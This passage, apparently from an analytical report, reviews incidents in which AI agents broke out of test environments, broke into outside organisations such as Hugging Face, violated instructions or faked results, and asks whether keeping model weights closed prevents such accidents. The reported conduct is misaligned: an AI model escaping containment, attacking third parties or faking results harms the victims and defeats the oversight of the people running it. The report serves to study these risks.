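The break-ins by Anthropic's models at three organisations showed that the problem was not limited to OpenAI. The Decoder reports that by the time METR called for independent inquiries, it had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of a test environment or faked results. That total includes both trivial cheating and serious break-ins, so it is a better guide to how widespread the behaviour is than to how much damage it has done.

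The cases have some causes in common. Developers gave capable agents difficult tasks, a reason to keep trying, and environments that turned out to have security gaps. Better security would have closed some of those gaps. But *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents won't break out of their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security alone to be enough as agents improve. Developers also need agents that stay within their task when they find a way out, and building them is a problem for safety research.

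These causes have little to do with whether the developer later sells access to the model or publishes it. Moonshot and Z.ai also test strong agents before they release them. Help Net Security reports that GLM-5.3 violated its instructions in some of Irregular's tests, so the tendency isn't confined to closed models. A model like that could cause an accident first at the developer, and then at any of the thousands of places where people download it.

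Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she personally considered the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The attack did limited damage and left a long record in readable text, but more capable agents might do more harm and leave less evidence.

### Whether the comparison is fair

The best-documented cases can be set side by side:

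| What happened | Weights | Who noticed | What the developer could do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 | Closed | OpenAI and Microsoft | Disrupt their operations |
| People used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons | Closed | Anthropic | Ban their accounts |
| An update to GPT-4o encouraged self-harm | Closed | Outside evaluators | Restore the earlier version |
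| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Closed, some unreleased | Hugging Face | Stop the agents and change its tests |
| People made abuse imagery with altered image models | Open | Outside investigators | Nothing about existing copies |

On this evidence, closed development limited some misuse but didn't prevent accidents at the developer. The Hugging Face attack alone shows that accidents can happen even when weights are private. How much misuse closed development prevented is unknown, because nobody knows what the banned users did next.

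METR's incidents don't show that closed developers are more accident-prone than open ones. The strongest agents of 2026 were closed, and an agent has to be quite capable before it can break into another company. If, hypothetically, closed developers ran 95% of the agents strong enough to cause the kind of incident METR counts, and open developers were equally careless, we would expect about 42 of METR's 44 incidents to involve closed developers.

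Differences in testing also distort the record of accidents. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke out during evaluations of their hacking ability, and a less careful developer might never have run those evaluations. It would have had no such accident to report, but it would have known less about its model, and its customers might have discovered the problem instead.

Detection also differs between the two regimes. The number of cases on record depends on how many investigators can trace to a model:

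recorded cases = actual cases × share traced to a model

Suppose that open models contributed to 200 crimes in a year and investigators traced 2% of them, while closed models contributed to 20 and the companies traced 60%. The public record would list four cases for open models and 12 for closed ones. Closed models would look three times as harmful although they had contributed to a tenth as many crimes. The true difference in detection could be smaller than in this invented example. But correcting the record requires knowing what share of crimes investigators trace, and there is no good estimate of that for open text models.

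Closed developers' accidents can also go unrecorded if they harm nobody outside the company. The public learned of the Hugging Face attack because an outside victim announced it, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The incidents of May and early July stayed inside the company, and OpenAI described them only after the later attack had become public. The record therefore probably understates the harm from misuse more for open models than for closed ones, and it probably also understates accidents inside closed companies.

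There are also too few serious cases to estimate how often they happen. The record consists of one large attack, three smaller breaches and a handful of disclosed bans, and it could look very different after another year, especially now that open models with strong hacking skills are widely available. Most of the evidence comes from companies describing themselves or testing their competitors, and only the Hugging Face attack has had an independent inquiry of any depth.

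The evidence about what causes incidents is stronger than any count of them. We know a good deal about why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and keeping the weights private did not prevent it. The model that did most of the damage had never left the company, and nobody had yet decided whether to release it.
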